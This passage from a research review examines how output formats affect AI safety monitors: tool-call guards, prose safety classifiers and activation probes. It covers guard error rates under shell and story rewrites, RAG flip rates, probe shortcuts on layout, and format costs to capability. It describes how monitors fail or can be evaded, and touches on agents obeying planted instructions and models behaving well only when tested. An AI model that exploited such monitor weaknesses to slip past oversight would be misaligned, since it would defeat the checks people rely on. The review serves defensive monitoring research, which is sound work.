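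The pattern is less uniform on AgentHarm, a dataset in which the user's request itself is usually malicious. TS-Guard's false-positive rate rose by 12.6 points under the shell form, but Nemotron's fell by 5.8 points with almost no change in detection. AgentDoG's rose by only 10.7 points, perhaps because it already blocked 88% of the harmless steps. StepGuard's error rates stayed nearly constant, partly because it newly missed ten unsafe steps and newly caught a similar number.

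All these figures describe accidental drift. Demirkiran and Ernstberger used one standard style for each notation and did not search for the version most likely to evade a guard. An attacker could try many versions, so the small number of new misses does not show how well the guards would perform against an attack.

### What the agent's rationale adds

A strict schema may have no field for the agent's rationale, so imposing it can remove information the guard was using. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested this separately by deleting the rationale and leaving the JSON call unchanged.

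The effect depended on the guard. Claude Sonnet 5 blocked 3.2 points fewer harmless AgentDojo actions and caught about as many attacks. The rationales in that dataset often repeat the planted instruction, which may have made harmless actions look suspicious. Llama, Nemotron and AgentDoG blocked 3.6, 5.0 and 11.9 points more harmless actions, respectively. StepGuard's verdicts on AgentDojo changed no more than they did under the placebo.

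To test what guards get from the rationale, Demirkiran and Ernstberger withheld the user's request from Gemini. Removing the rationale as well lowered its detection rate on AgentHarm by 4.4 points. When Gemini could see the request, removing the rationale didn't reduce its detections. They conclude that guards infer the agent's intent from the rationale, but the evidence supports only the narrower claim that Gemini relies on the rationale when it has no better source of intent. They didn't run this control on the specialised guards, so it can't explain why AgentDoG reacted so strongly.

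An operator who introduces a schema without a rationale field should treat this as a change to the guard's input and remeasure the guard's error rates. There can still be good reasons to remove the rationale, as with Anthropic's guard for Claude Code.

### Why StepGuard held up

StepGuard and TS-Guard differ in many ways, so it is hard to say which difference protected StepGuard. Mou and colleagues trained TS-Guard by reinforcement learning on about 2,200 steps. The guard writes a short analysis, then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the action is connected to an attack, and whether the action is safe. Each wrong judgment removes a third of the reward.

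Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard on 7,000 examples drawn from groups of related runs. For each group, they generated a run with one unsafe action, then kept everything before that action and generated two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it notices the danger and finds a safe way to carry on. They also added an unrelated harmless run with the same tools. A guard can't do well on this data by learning that certain tools are dangerous. The harmless runs seem to have helped. Adding them raised F1, a score that combines precision with the share of harmful actions caught, from 69.2 to 75.2 on the AgentHarm part of TS-Bench.

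StepGuard may have remained stable simply because its training data included harmless shell commands, rather than because of the contrast between examples. Zheng and colleagues generated matched authorised and unauthorised uses of 15 sensitive tools, one of which is called shell_command. If this explanation is right, the shell form was already in distribution for StepGuard, and the result is only weak evidence of how it would handle notations it has never seen.

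Neither model size nor input format is a sufficient explanation by itself. StepGuard has only four billion parameters, but AgentDoG is also small, and the version that Zheng and colleagues tested starts from the same base model. StepGuard takes a parsed record and TS-Guard takes text, but AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron also take parsed records, and their verdicts all shifted more than TS-Guard's. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say they can't identify the property that matters from only five guards. Retraining StepGuard without the shell examples, then without the contrasting runs, and repeating the shell test each time could help identify it.

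In this experiment, there is an easy fix for the guards whose verdicts changed with the format. A parser of about forty lines turns the Python or shell version back into the original JSON call before the guard reads it, which restores the original verdict exactly. This works because Demirkiran and Ernstberger's program produced the rewritten versions and made them reversible. Real agents write scripts with loops, variables and downloads, and many of these scripts have no single tool call to recover. The parser is a simple case of translating outputs into a canonical form, the one surface form that the monitor reads.

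### Writing style and text classifiers

Classifiers that read ordinary prose can be sensitive to style too, and here the mistakes can be more dangerous. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 model responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each as a list of bullet points, as news and as a story. Human annotators labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels and agreed with them at least 99% of the time. Four open safety classifiers then judged the originals and the rewrites. The stories gave these results:

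| Classifier | Harmful missed, original | Harmful missed, story | Harmless flagged, original | Harmless flagged, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Three of the four classifiers became more permissive, the opposite of what the shell form did to TS-Guard. Only 50 of the responses were harmful, so HarmBench's 24-point increase amounts to 12 responses and WildGuard's 10-point increase to five. Bullet points raised every classifier's accuracy, but by only one or two responses in 100, which could easily be chance. The news style doubled HarmBench's miss rate to 24% and made little difference to the others.

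The bullet-point results are still informative, because a format constraint would also keep a harmful answer's content and change its layout. The classifiers caught the harmful answers about as well in list form as in the original, which mildly supports the premise that harmful content remains detectable once the format is fixed, at least when nobody is trying to hide it. However, a JSON schema wouldn't produce this benefit on its own, because if it has a free-text field for the answer, the model can put a story there. The operator would have to constrain the style of the prose, and a grammar can require bullet points much more easily than it can forbid a narrative tone.

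### A shift that no output format removes

Many chatbots look up documents related to the user's question and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A classifier that reads the prompt then receives these documents as well. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, measured the effect with a *flip rate*. If g(x) is the classifier's verdict on an item and g(x′) is its verdict on the same item with documents added, then

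flip rate = (number of items for which g(x) ≠ g(x′)) / (number of items).

The measure requires no labels, so researchers can easily apply it to a large dataset. But it counts corrections and new mistakes alike, so they have to label the flips to tell the two apart.

She et al. tested three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on 6,795 harmful questions, each with five Wikipedia passages added. When the classifiers judged only the question, the passages flipped 10.9% of verdicts on average, and 72% of those flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate, at 24%.

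Researchers added passages to the prompts but kept each response word for word the same. This flipped an average of 8.4% of the classifiers' verdicts on the responses. The researchers labelled 150 of the flips by hand, and 64% were new mistakes. No constraint on the model's output could have prevented these mistakes, because the output never changed.

One passage was enough to cause most of the flips, and further passages added few. Random passages from Wikipedia also flipped many verdicts, so a passage doesn't have to be relevant to have this effect. When She and colleagues repeated the test on harmless questions, most of the flipped verdicts on the questions corrected false alarms. They suggest that harmless reference text pushes a classifier towards "safe" whatever the question, which reduces false alarms but also makes it miss real harm.

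Part of the flip rate may be noise. ToolRosetta's placebo showed that some guards change a few percent of their verdicts when the input changes by a single space, and She et al. did not subtract such a baseline. But noise alone wouldn't explain why the flips lean towards "safe" on both harmful and harmless questions.

Neither of the two tested remedies helped much. More reasoning reduced the larger gpt-oss model's flip rate by about 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 points on responses. An instruction to ignore the documents lowered the flip rate on responses for all five classifiers, but for four of them it increased the share of flips on questions that were new mistakes. An operator could instead withhold the documents from the classifier, but it would then miss any instructions an attacker had planted in them.

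### Clean JSON is not enough

A fixed format also helps only if the monitor can read it. In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) took successful agent runs, used a program to insert one of 12 kinds of fault into each, and tested 13 general-purpose models and seven specialised guardrails on the altered runs. Across models, performance correlated with the ability to spot unsupported claims in text based on structured data (0.79) and with coding ability (0.63), but had almost no correlation with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers).

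Chen and colleagues conclude that a guard has to understand nested JSON before it can reason about intent. The strongest general-purpose models were also stable in ToolRosetta, which fits this conclusion. But Chen and colleagues did not vary the format of the runs, and their choice of faults favours their conclusion. Seven of the 12 faults are errors in tool definitions or arguments, such as a missing type or an outdated tool, rather than attacks. Models that are good with structured data are, unsurprisingly, good at finding such errors.

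Classifiers can perform poorly even when their input is orderly. Chen and colleagues gave models structured records of tool calls and asked whether each run was safe or unsafe. The best balanced accuracy was 62.8%, where guessing gives 50%. Most general-purpose models flagged almost everything, and most specialised guardrails flagged very little. Qwen3-14B improved from 48% to 84% when it was asked instead to label each run as harmless or as one of four kinds of risk.

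### Which classifiers gain from a fixed format

Constraining the output format is most promising for a guard like TS-Guard, which was trained on one notation, when it monitors an agent that writes shell commands. The constraint should greatly reduce false alarms, provided that the agent can work without general code tools. StepGuard and the strongest general-purpose models had almost no format problem to fix, at least in the notations that Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested. Among the prose classifiers, HarmBench and ShieldGemma could get a lower miss rate, which is more valuable than fewer false alarms, but this would take a rule about style, which a schema doesn't normally contain.

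Classifiers trained on chat are a poor choice when the main danger is a hijacked agent. In Mou and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 caught 81% of the unsafe steps in AgentHarm but only 22% of those in AgentDojo, and Qwen3Guard, a similar classifier, caught 85% and 2%. The steps in both datasets have the same layout but differ in the kind of harm. AgentHarm's requests are openly malicious, like the conversations such classifiers learn from. A hijacked agent may take an action that looks innocent unless the classifier compares it with what the user wanted, and no output format can make that comparison for it.

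Before restricting what an agent can write, an operator could test whether format matters by rewriting a sample of logged actions and comparing the guard's verdicts on the two versions. This would cost about as much as the main ToolRosetta runs, on which Demirkiran and Ernstberger spent about $200 in fees for hosted models and $32 in computing time for the models they ran themselves.

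## How format changes the readings of activation probes

Changes of format can affect an activation probe even though, unlike a guard such as TS-Guard, it doesn't read the text itself. A model's activations reflect the layout of a text as well as its meaning, and a probe can pick up either. Most of the evidence comes from prompts, because researchers have mostly built probes to catch harmful requests.

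### Training a probe

A developer runs labelled examples through the model and records the activations at one layer, which gives a list *x* of several thousand numbers for each example. The developer then fits weights *w* and a constant *b* to make σ(w·x + b) high for harmful examples and low for harmless ones. Logistic regression does this by minimising the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. A simpler method, difference of means, subtracts the average activation of the harmless examples from that of the harmful ones and uses the result as *w*.

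A probe often has more weights than training examples. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes with between 3,584 and 5,120 weights to 450 prompts. With that many weights, many directions separate the training examples perfectly. Logistic regression usually penalises large weights, which favours features that differ a lot between the classes, because a small weight on such a feature is enough to separate them. If the harmful examples have one layout and the harmless ones another, layout is likely to be one of those features.

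### Combining the scores of many tokens

The model computes activations for every token, so the developer also has to decide which tokens count toward the probe's reading. The table lists common pooling rules, where s_j is the score of token *j* in a text of *n* tokens. Kramár and colleagues tested all of them except the first.

| Pooling rule | Score of the whole text |
|---|---|
| Last token | s_n |
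| Mean | The average of all token scores |
| Moving average | The highest value of e_j, where e_j = ½·s_j + ½·e_(j−1) |
| Attention | A weighted average, with weights computed from the activations |
| MultiMax | The highest token score |
| Rolling attention | The highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens |

The last three usually have several sets of learned weights and combine the results.

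Format affects each rule for aggregating token scores differently. A last-token probe may read a full stop in one format and a closing brace in another. A mean gives every bracket and field name the same weight as a word of content, so long field names in a schema can drown out the signal from a short harmful argument. A maximum ignores most of the layout, but one odd token can produce a high score.

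### Why layout is an easy feature to learn

A simplified example shows how little it takes for layout to dominate. Suppose each activation is the sum of a content part, a layout part and some noise:

x = c·y·u + g·f·v + noise.

Here *y* is +1 for harmful items and −1 for harmless ones, and *f* is +1 for JSON and −1 for prose. The directions *u* and *v* have length 1 and are perpendicular, and *c* and *g* are the sizes of the two effects. Half of the training examples are harmful and half are in JSON. If ρ is the correlation between *y* and *f* in the training data, the difference of means points along c·u + ρ·g·v. Leaving out the noise, the score of an item is then

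c²·y + ρ·g²·f.

Layout outweighs content when ρ·g² exceeds c². If layout moves the activations three times as far as harmfulness does (c = 1, g = 3), this happens at any correlation ρ above 1/9. The correlation already reaches 1/9 when about 56% of the harmful examples and 44% of the harmless ones are in JSON.

If all the harmful training examples are in JSON and all the harmless ones are in prose, the probe gives harmful JSON a score of 10, harmless JSON 8, harmful prose −8 and harmless prose −10. With a threshold of 0, it flags all JSON and no prose. Logistic regression is less prone to this error because it can discount layout if enough training examples break the pattern, but it can't correct the error when every example fits the pattern.

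### Benchmark format mistaken for an evaluation

Something close to this extreme case has occurred in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Developers care about this ability because safety tests are misleading if a model behaves well only when tested. Researchers trained probes to separate benchmark questions from real chats and took high accuracy as a sign of evaluation awareness. But benchmark questions also differ from chats in format, and often have lettered answer options.

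Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated purpose from format with four sets of prompts. The first two were the usual questions from standard benchmarks and opening messages of real chats. For the third, the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote real chat messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The fourth set contained opening lines from a dialogue test, which have no benchmark layout. Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the chats, then trained logistic-regression probes on the last-token activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the share of each set that a probe classified as an evaluation.

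| Training data | Benchmark questions | Dialogue-test lines | Real chats | Chats in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and real chats only | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| All four sets | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The probe trained on the usual data was almost always wrong when a text's format did not match its purpose. It classified 94.5% of the rewritten chats as evaluations, and none of the lines from the dialogue test. These figures are for layer 24 of the model, and the other layers Devbunova reports gave almost the same result. Rewriting the chats in a formal academic tone, without a benchmark layout, had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to structure rather than tone.

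An early version of the experiment understated the problem because DeepSeek-V3 had accidentally filled in answers to some of the rewritten questions. The probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations. Removing the answers raised this to 94–95%.

Training on all four sets removed the correlation between format and label, and most of the errors disappeared. This is evidence that decorrelated training removes a particular shortcut, but it doesn't show that the new probe recognises evaluations in general. Devbunova tested it on held-out examples from the same four sources, so it may have learned to recognise the sources, or DeepSeek-V3's writing style. It also classified none of the prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluations, although both are safety benchmarks.

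### One concept, many directions

The words around a task can have a similar effect. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six wordings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use. Noël then computed a difference-of-means direction for each of the 36 possible pairs, keeping the task text byte-identical.

Noël compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions computed from the same pair of wordings, on different halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.3749, an angle of about 68°, but some of those pairs share a wording. Noël's finding that 27.3% of the variance is common to all the wordings implies a cosine of about 0.27 for pairs that share none.

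Pooling doesn't explain the difference. With last-token activations instead of averages, the two cosines were 0.9835 and 0.3520.

More tasks wouldn't help much either, since a single task recovered a direction almost exactly (a cosine of 0.9925). A developer may therefore learn little more about the right direction from 10,000 training examples generated from one template than from a handful. Noël estimates that comparing models reliably takes about nine wordings, on the generous assumption that the models differ as much as published scores suggest. Across the 36 pairs, the correlation between a probe's score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, so the choice of wording could even reverse a conclusion.

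The 0.37 does not measure format alone, because different wordings can also express different ideas. Noël also found that a probe can do well on the test set researchers had used to score such probes even if it doesn't measure the concept it is named after. A classifier that only counted words could separate the test set's two classes with an AUC of 0.993. (AUC is the chance that a random positive item scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When Noël built a direction from scrambled labels, which carried no information about evaluation, it still reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores.

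### Harmful requests and their phrasing

Probes for harmful requests can have the same weakness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on last-token activations from seven open models, each time using one dataset of harmless prompts and one of harmful prompts. The classifiers were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets.

Probes trained on one dataset missed most harmful prompts from other datasets. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on BeaverTailsEval caught 29% of the prompts in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench, while one trained on ForbiddenQuestions caught 7.5% and 15%. Larger models did no better, and with Gemma 3 27B, a probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions caught none of the HarmBench prompts. The probes still passed 79% to 95% of harmless prompts from an unfamiliar dataset, so they failed mainly by letting harmful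 ones through.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts. With Llama and AdvBench, the false-positive rate was 79% on the cleaned prompts and 4% on the paraphrases. Across the three models in this test, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of the paraphrases.

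Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes rely on instructional phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness. The results on the cleaned prompts support this well. The paraphrases are weaker evidence because all of them were harmless, so a probe that classifies any unfamiliar phrasing as harmless would score just as well on them. The collapse on new datasets suggests that the probes did roughly that. Paraphrasing the harmful prompts too would have measured how many of them the probes miss when the phrasing changes.

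When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset. The models may therefore contain the information a probe needs, although it might appear in their activations only when they are asked whether a prompt is safe.

Training on matched examples can make a probe rely less on surface cues. Tsatsos used XSTest, a dataset in which harmless and harmful prompts contain the same alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". On prompt types left out of training, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC. On a second collection of prompts, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.20, but the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, which suggests they still relied partly on surface cues.

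### Both classes need the same format

A format constraint helps a probe only if both the harmful and the harmless examples in the probe's training data are in the required format.

Suppose a developer trains a probe on harmful examples from red-team chats, in which testers try to elicit harmful answers, and harmless examples from an agent's logs. If the chats are in prose and the logs are in JSON, the probe learns to associate JSON with harmlessness. It may then pass everything when the operator forces every output into JSON. If the harmful examples were in JSON and the harmless ones in prose, it might instead flag everything. Passing everything is harder to notice, because a probe that flags nothing has a false-positive rate of zero.

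Moving the threshold could correct some of these errors. In the simplified example, harmful JSON still scores two points above harmless JSON, so a threshold halfway between them would work if there were no noise. But a probe that responds to layout also picks up noise along the layout direction. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the noise in this probe's score is √10 (about 3.2) times as large, relative to the two-point gap, as it would be for a probe that responded only to content. Devbunova reports the share of prompts on each side of the threshold but not how well the probe ranked prompts within one format, so it is unclear how much a new threshold would have helped in that case.

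When both classes share a format, the layout term cancels out of the difference of means, but the probe can still learn other shortcuts. For example, if most of the harmful records in the training data call the same tool, the probe can learn the tool's name even if every record follows the same schema.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) offers some evidence that matching the format and breaking spurious correlations both help probes. The paper started with a probe for true and false statements that did little better than chance when the model played a persona that asserts falsehoods. The probe improved markedly when it read the token that ends the model's turn instead of the last word of the statement, and it improved again with the usual chat formatting. The best version also used training questions that broke a spurious correlation in the original data.

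### A fixed ending

Format can also help by fixing the text just before the position the probe reads. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added about three ordinary slips to each user message, such as a typo in the last word or a full stop in place of a question mark. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate in each case, a last-token probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 97.4% of malicious messages without the slips and 85.4% with them.

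A typo mostly affected the activations near it. It rotated the activation at its own token by 43° to 56° on average, but within about ten tokens the effect had shrunk to less than 15% of that. Probes that pooled over the whole message lost at most half a point. When David and colleagues put a typo in every second word, attention and MultiMax probes lost about 4 points, and a probe that averaged over the message lost 17.

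David and colleagues then added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after each message and retrained the last-token probe to read at the end of it. They ran this text on a branch of the model's computation that they later discarded, so it didn't affect the reply. The loss fell from 12 points to 0.6. Training the original probe on messages with typos instead left a loss of 3.7 points.

A JSON record also has a fixed ending, but the closing quotation mark and brace are only a token or two. If activations in outputs behave as they do in user messages, a free-text field just before the brace would still disturb a last-token probe. An operator could add a suffix for the probe, as David and colleagues did, or put the fields with fixed values last. Both ideas need testing on outputs, since that study tested only user messages.

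### Google DeepMind's Gemini probes

A prompt's length can also make a probe fail. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on prompts in which a harmful request came before, after or between whole repositories of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They also tested the probes on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as narratives.

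| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Narrative attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Taking the mean of a probe's token scores fails on long prompts because a 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt gets only one nine-thousandth of the weight. Taking the maximum avoids this but gives harmless text more chances to trigger an alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, independently of the others, about 59% of harmless prompts of that length would contain at least one. Rolling attention averages over ten tokens before taking the maximum, so an isolated spike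 counts for less. Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments. Training on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable architecture, such as a better pooling rule, and varied training data. They also trained on conversations that turn malicious over several messages, and on harmless lookalikes such as questions about past security breaches. The rolling-attention probe still missed 26% of the multi-message attacks, 8.6% of ordinary short attacks and 42.5% of narrative ones. The narratives are the closest thing in this study to a change of format, although they may also hide the attacker's purpose better.

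Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the probe with a language model. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and leaves the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When about 8% of cases went to the language model, the combination had a lower weighted error than either monitor alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the language model's cost, though the margins of error were wide.

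This arrangement helps with unfamiliar formats only if they produce middling scores, and the layout shortcut in the simplified example produces extreme ones. A prompt with a confident wrong score never reaches the language model, so an operator would benefit from also sending it some of the confident cases as a check.

### Probes that read outputs

The Gemini probes monitor inputs, and Kramár and colleagues leave outputs to future work. There is less evidence about probes that read outputs.

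Cunningham and colleagues give the most detailed account. They trained a probe to monitor Claude Sonnet 4's answers as the model writes them. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the opening of a harmful answer may be harmless, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving that opening a low score. They therefore averaged the token scores over 16 tokens, then weighted the loss at each position in proportion to exp(z), where z is the averaged score. Positions with low scores add little to the loss, so the probe can give a harmless opening a low score with little penalty. The loss still heavily penalises a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange.

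The probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks in about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. It caught attacks almost as well as a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Cunningham and colleagues did not vary the format of the answers. Moving from prose to short records could hide harmful content from a probe that averages scores across tokens. Suppose a harmful file path takes up four tokens that score +6 each, and the 12 surrounding tokens, which are braces and field names, score −4 each. The average is −1.5, so the probe does not flag the record. In a prose answer about the same action, more of the tokens might carry evidence of harm. An operator who imposes a schema may have to retrain such a probe with a shorter window, in addition to checking for the effects of forced tokens.

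### Changes to the model and its servers

A fixed format does not protect a probe from changes to the model itself. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, updated the models in 12 ways and ran the old probes on the new activations. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA or similar methods, which train a small set of added weights, lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes for refusal were the least.

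In a smaller check of 12 cases, probes on responses lost 0.082 in AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes on prompts. Training a model to follow a schema is also fine-tuning, so it could make the outputs more regular but the probe less accurate.

A probe that gets worse when its model changes can be repaired without new labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though Duan counted a case as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUC or got back above 0.70.

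Tsatsos got better results without any repair. Probes trained on four base models kept almost the same AUC on chat and reasoning models derived from them, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°. The two studies may not conflict, since Tsatsos trained on XSTest, as Duan did for the refusal probes, and those had a large drop in only 8% of cases.

Probe readings from the same model can differ between servers. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, varied the numerical precision and the number of requests processed together. At the end of a prompt, these variations changed only 0.076% of the probes' verdicts. During generation, rounding differences sometimes led the model to choose a different word, after which the text diverged. The verdict changed in 12.9% of the cases where the text differed, but in at most 0.15% of those where it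 was the same. Verdicts changed equally in both directions, so overall accuracy barely changed. A schema would prevent such divergence wherever it allows only one token, but not inside a free-text field.

### Badly set alarm thresholds

A probe can rank outputs well and still be a poor alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tried to predict whether an agent in AgentDojo would carry out a planted instruction it had just read. One probe had an AUC of 0.92 but, at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once.

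Gao's main probe had the opposite problem at a looser setting. Its threshold was meant to give at most 10% false alarms but gave 18.7% on new tasks. Only the users' tasks had changed, not the agent or the type of attack, so a format constraint would probably not have prevented the extra false alarms.

False alarms add up over a task, as they do with tool-call guards. A probe that wrongly flags 5% of harmless checks interrupts about 40% of harmless tasks with ten independent checks. Gao therefore sets thresholds using the highest score in each harmless case instead of the scores of individual checks.

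Suppose an operator sets a probe's alarm threshold at the highest score among *m* independent harmless tasks. The threshold is too low only if none of those tasks scored in the top 5% of all harmless tasks, which happens with probability 0.95^m. To be 95% sure of keeping false alarms below 5%, the operator therefore needs at least 59 tasks. In a second experiment, with an agent that used a web browser, Gao had only 23 and so set no threshold. An operator who introduces a schema has to collect these tasks again, because scores from before the change come from a different format.

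## What a fixed format costs in capability

A model may answer less accurately when it has to use a fixed format. Researchers call this loss the format tax, defined as the model's score when it answers freely minus its score when it must use the format. If a schema greatly reduces accuracy, the operator has a strong reason to drop it, even if it helps the monitor a lot.

### The first measurements

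Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, asked models to put their reasoning and their answer into separate fields of a JSON, XML or YAML record. They averaged each score over several wordings of the prompt. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, JSON gave these scores:

| Model | Free text | JSON, no schema in the prompt | JSON, schema in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
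| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

Some of this loss comes from parsing errors rather than weaker reasoning. About 60% of Claude's JSON outputs on this test had parsing errors, which may account for much of its drop. But such errors can't explain much of Llama's drop from 70.1% to 28.0% when it had to use JSON to join the last letters of four names, because only 0.15% of its outputs had them.

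Field order also mattered. JSON mode, a setting that makes a model return valid JSON without enforcing a particular schema, reduced GPT-3.5's score on the last-letter task from 56.7% to 1.8%. In every response, the model had written the answer field before the reasoning field, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. An engine that enforces field order prevents this. Tam and colleagues later tested GPT-4o mini with an enforced schema. It scored 91.7% on GSM8K, compared with 94.6% in free text, and 86.1% on last letters, compared with 83.1% in free text.

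Models often classified more accurately when they answered in JSON. Gemini's accuracy at choosing among 49 diseases rose from 41.6% in free text to 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format helps by narrowing the possible answers. If so, a fixed format may reduce accuracy less for tool calls that mostly involve picking values from a list than it did for mathematics.

Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, disputes the losses on behalf of .txt, a company that develops structured generation. He points out that the prompts for free text and for JSON mode were not equivalent. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to "use the tool" without describing any tool or mentioning JSON. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored 78% on GSM8K with an enforced structure and 77% without it, and 77% on last letters with the structure and 73% without it. The company has an interest in this result, and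 the four-point gain on last letters is only six of 150 questions, but the criticism of the prompts is sound. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, found that two other prompts in Tam and colleagues' materials list seven answer choices but tell the model there are four.

The type of model may also matter. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo compared 11 models and found that base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, often benefited from constrained decoding, while instruction-tuned models frequently got worse at generation tasks.

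### Separating the prompt from the decoder

An operator who introduces a schema usually both requests the format in the prompt and enforces it in the decoder. Lee and colleagues measured separately how much each step reduced capability, using ten models and four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX). Their reasoning tests were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles.

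The baseline prompt contained only the task. The other prompts added a description of the grammar, some examples, or both. Lee and colleagues ran each prompt with and without constrained decoding. Comparing the baseline with a format prompt, both without constrained decoding, measures how much the format instruction reduces capability. Turning on constrained decoding under the same format prompt then measures how much the decoder reduces it.

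For the six open-weight models, the instruction lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and the decoder lowered them by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues also tested each of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, and found a significant effect in 39. In 36 of those, the effect appeared with the instruction alone.

Averaged over the reasoning tests, formats and prompts, the changes in accuracy were:

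| Model | Free answer | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
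| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Asking for a format without enforcing it seems like a poor choice for someone running a monitor. The instruction causes most of the capability loss, yet with the instruction alone, only 55.7% of the open-weight models' outputs followed the format. Enforcing the format during decoding raised this to 92.2%, with little further loss of capability.

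The loss in capability may come partly from shorter reasoning. Formatted answers were shorter than the same model's free answer to the same question 71% of the time. Correct answers became wrong most often where the length changed most, in either direction, and this pattern was nearly the same whether or not the format was enforced. This is only a correlation, since harder questions could change both length and accuracy.

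The scoring method can exaggerate how much a fixed format reduces capability. Lee and colleagues first used a program to extract and compare the mathematics answers, but it missed correct answers written in unfamiliar markup. When they had a language model judge whether answers were equivalent, the average measured loss on mathematics fell from 10.1 points to 6.6.

Five models also wrote worse when they had to use LaTeX, losing between 4.8 and 15.7 points of judged quality. Removing the markup before judging made little difference, so the lower scores weren't simply caused by the judge seeing code. A format can also make outputs less varied. *The Price of Format* (2025) found the most diverse outputs where the formatting was minimal. Less variety hurts a writing assistant, but it might help a monitor, because less varied outputs are less likely to drift away from the monitor's training data.

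### Closed models and unfamiliar grammars

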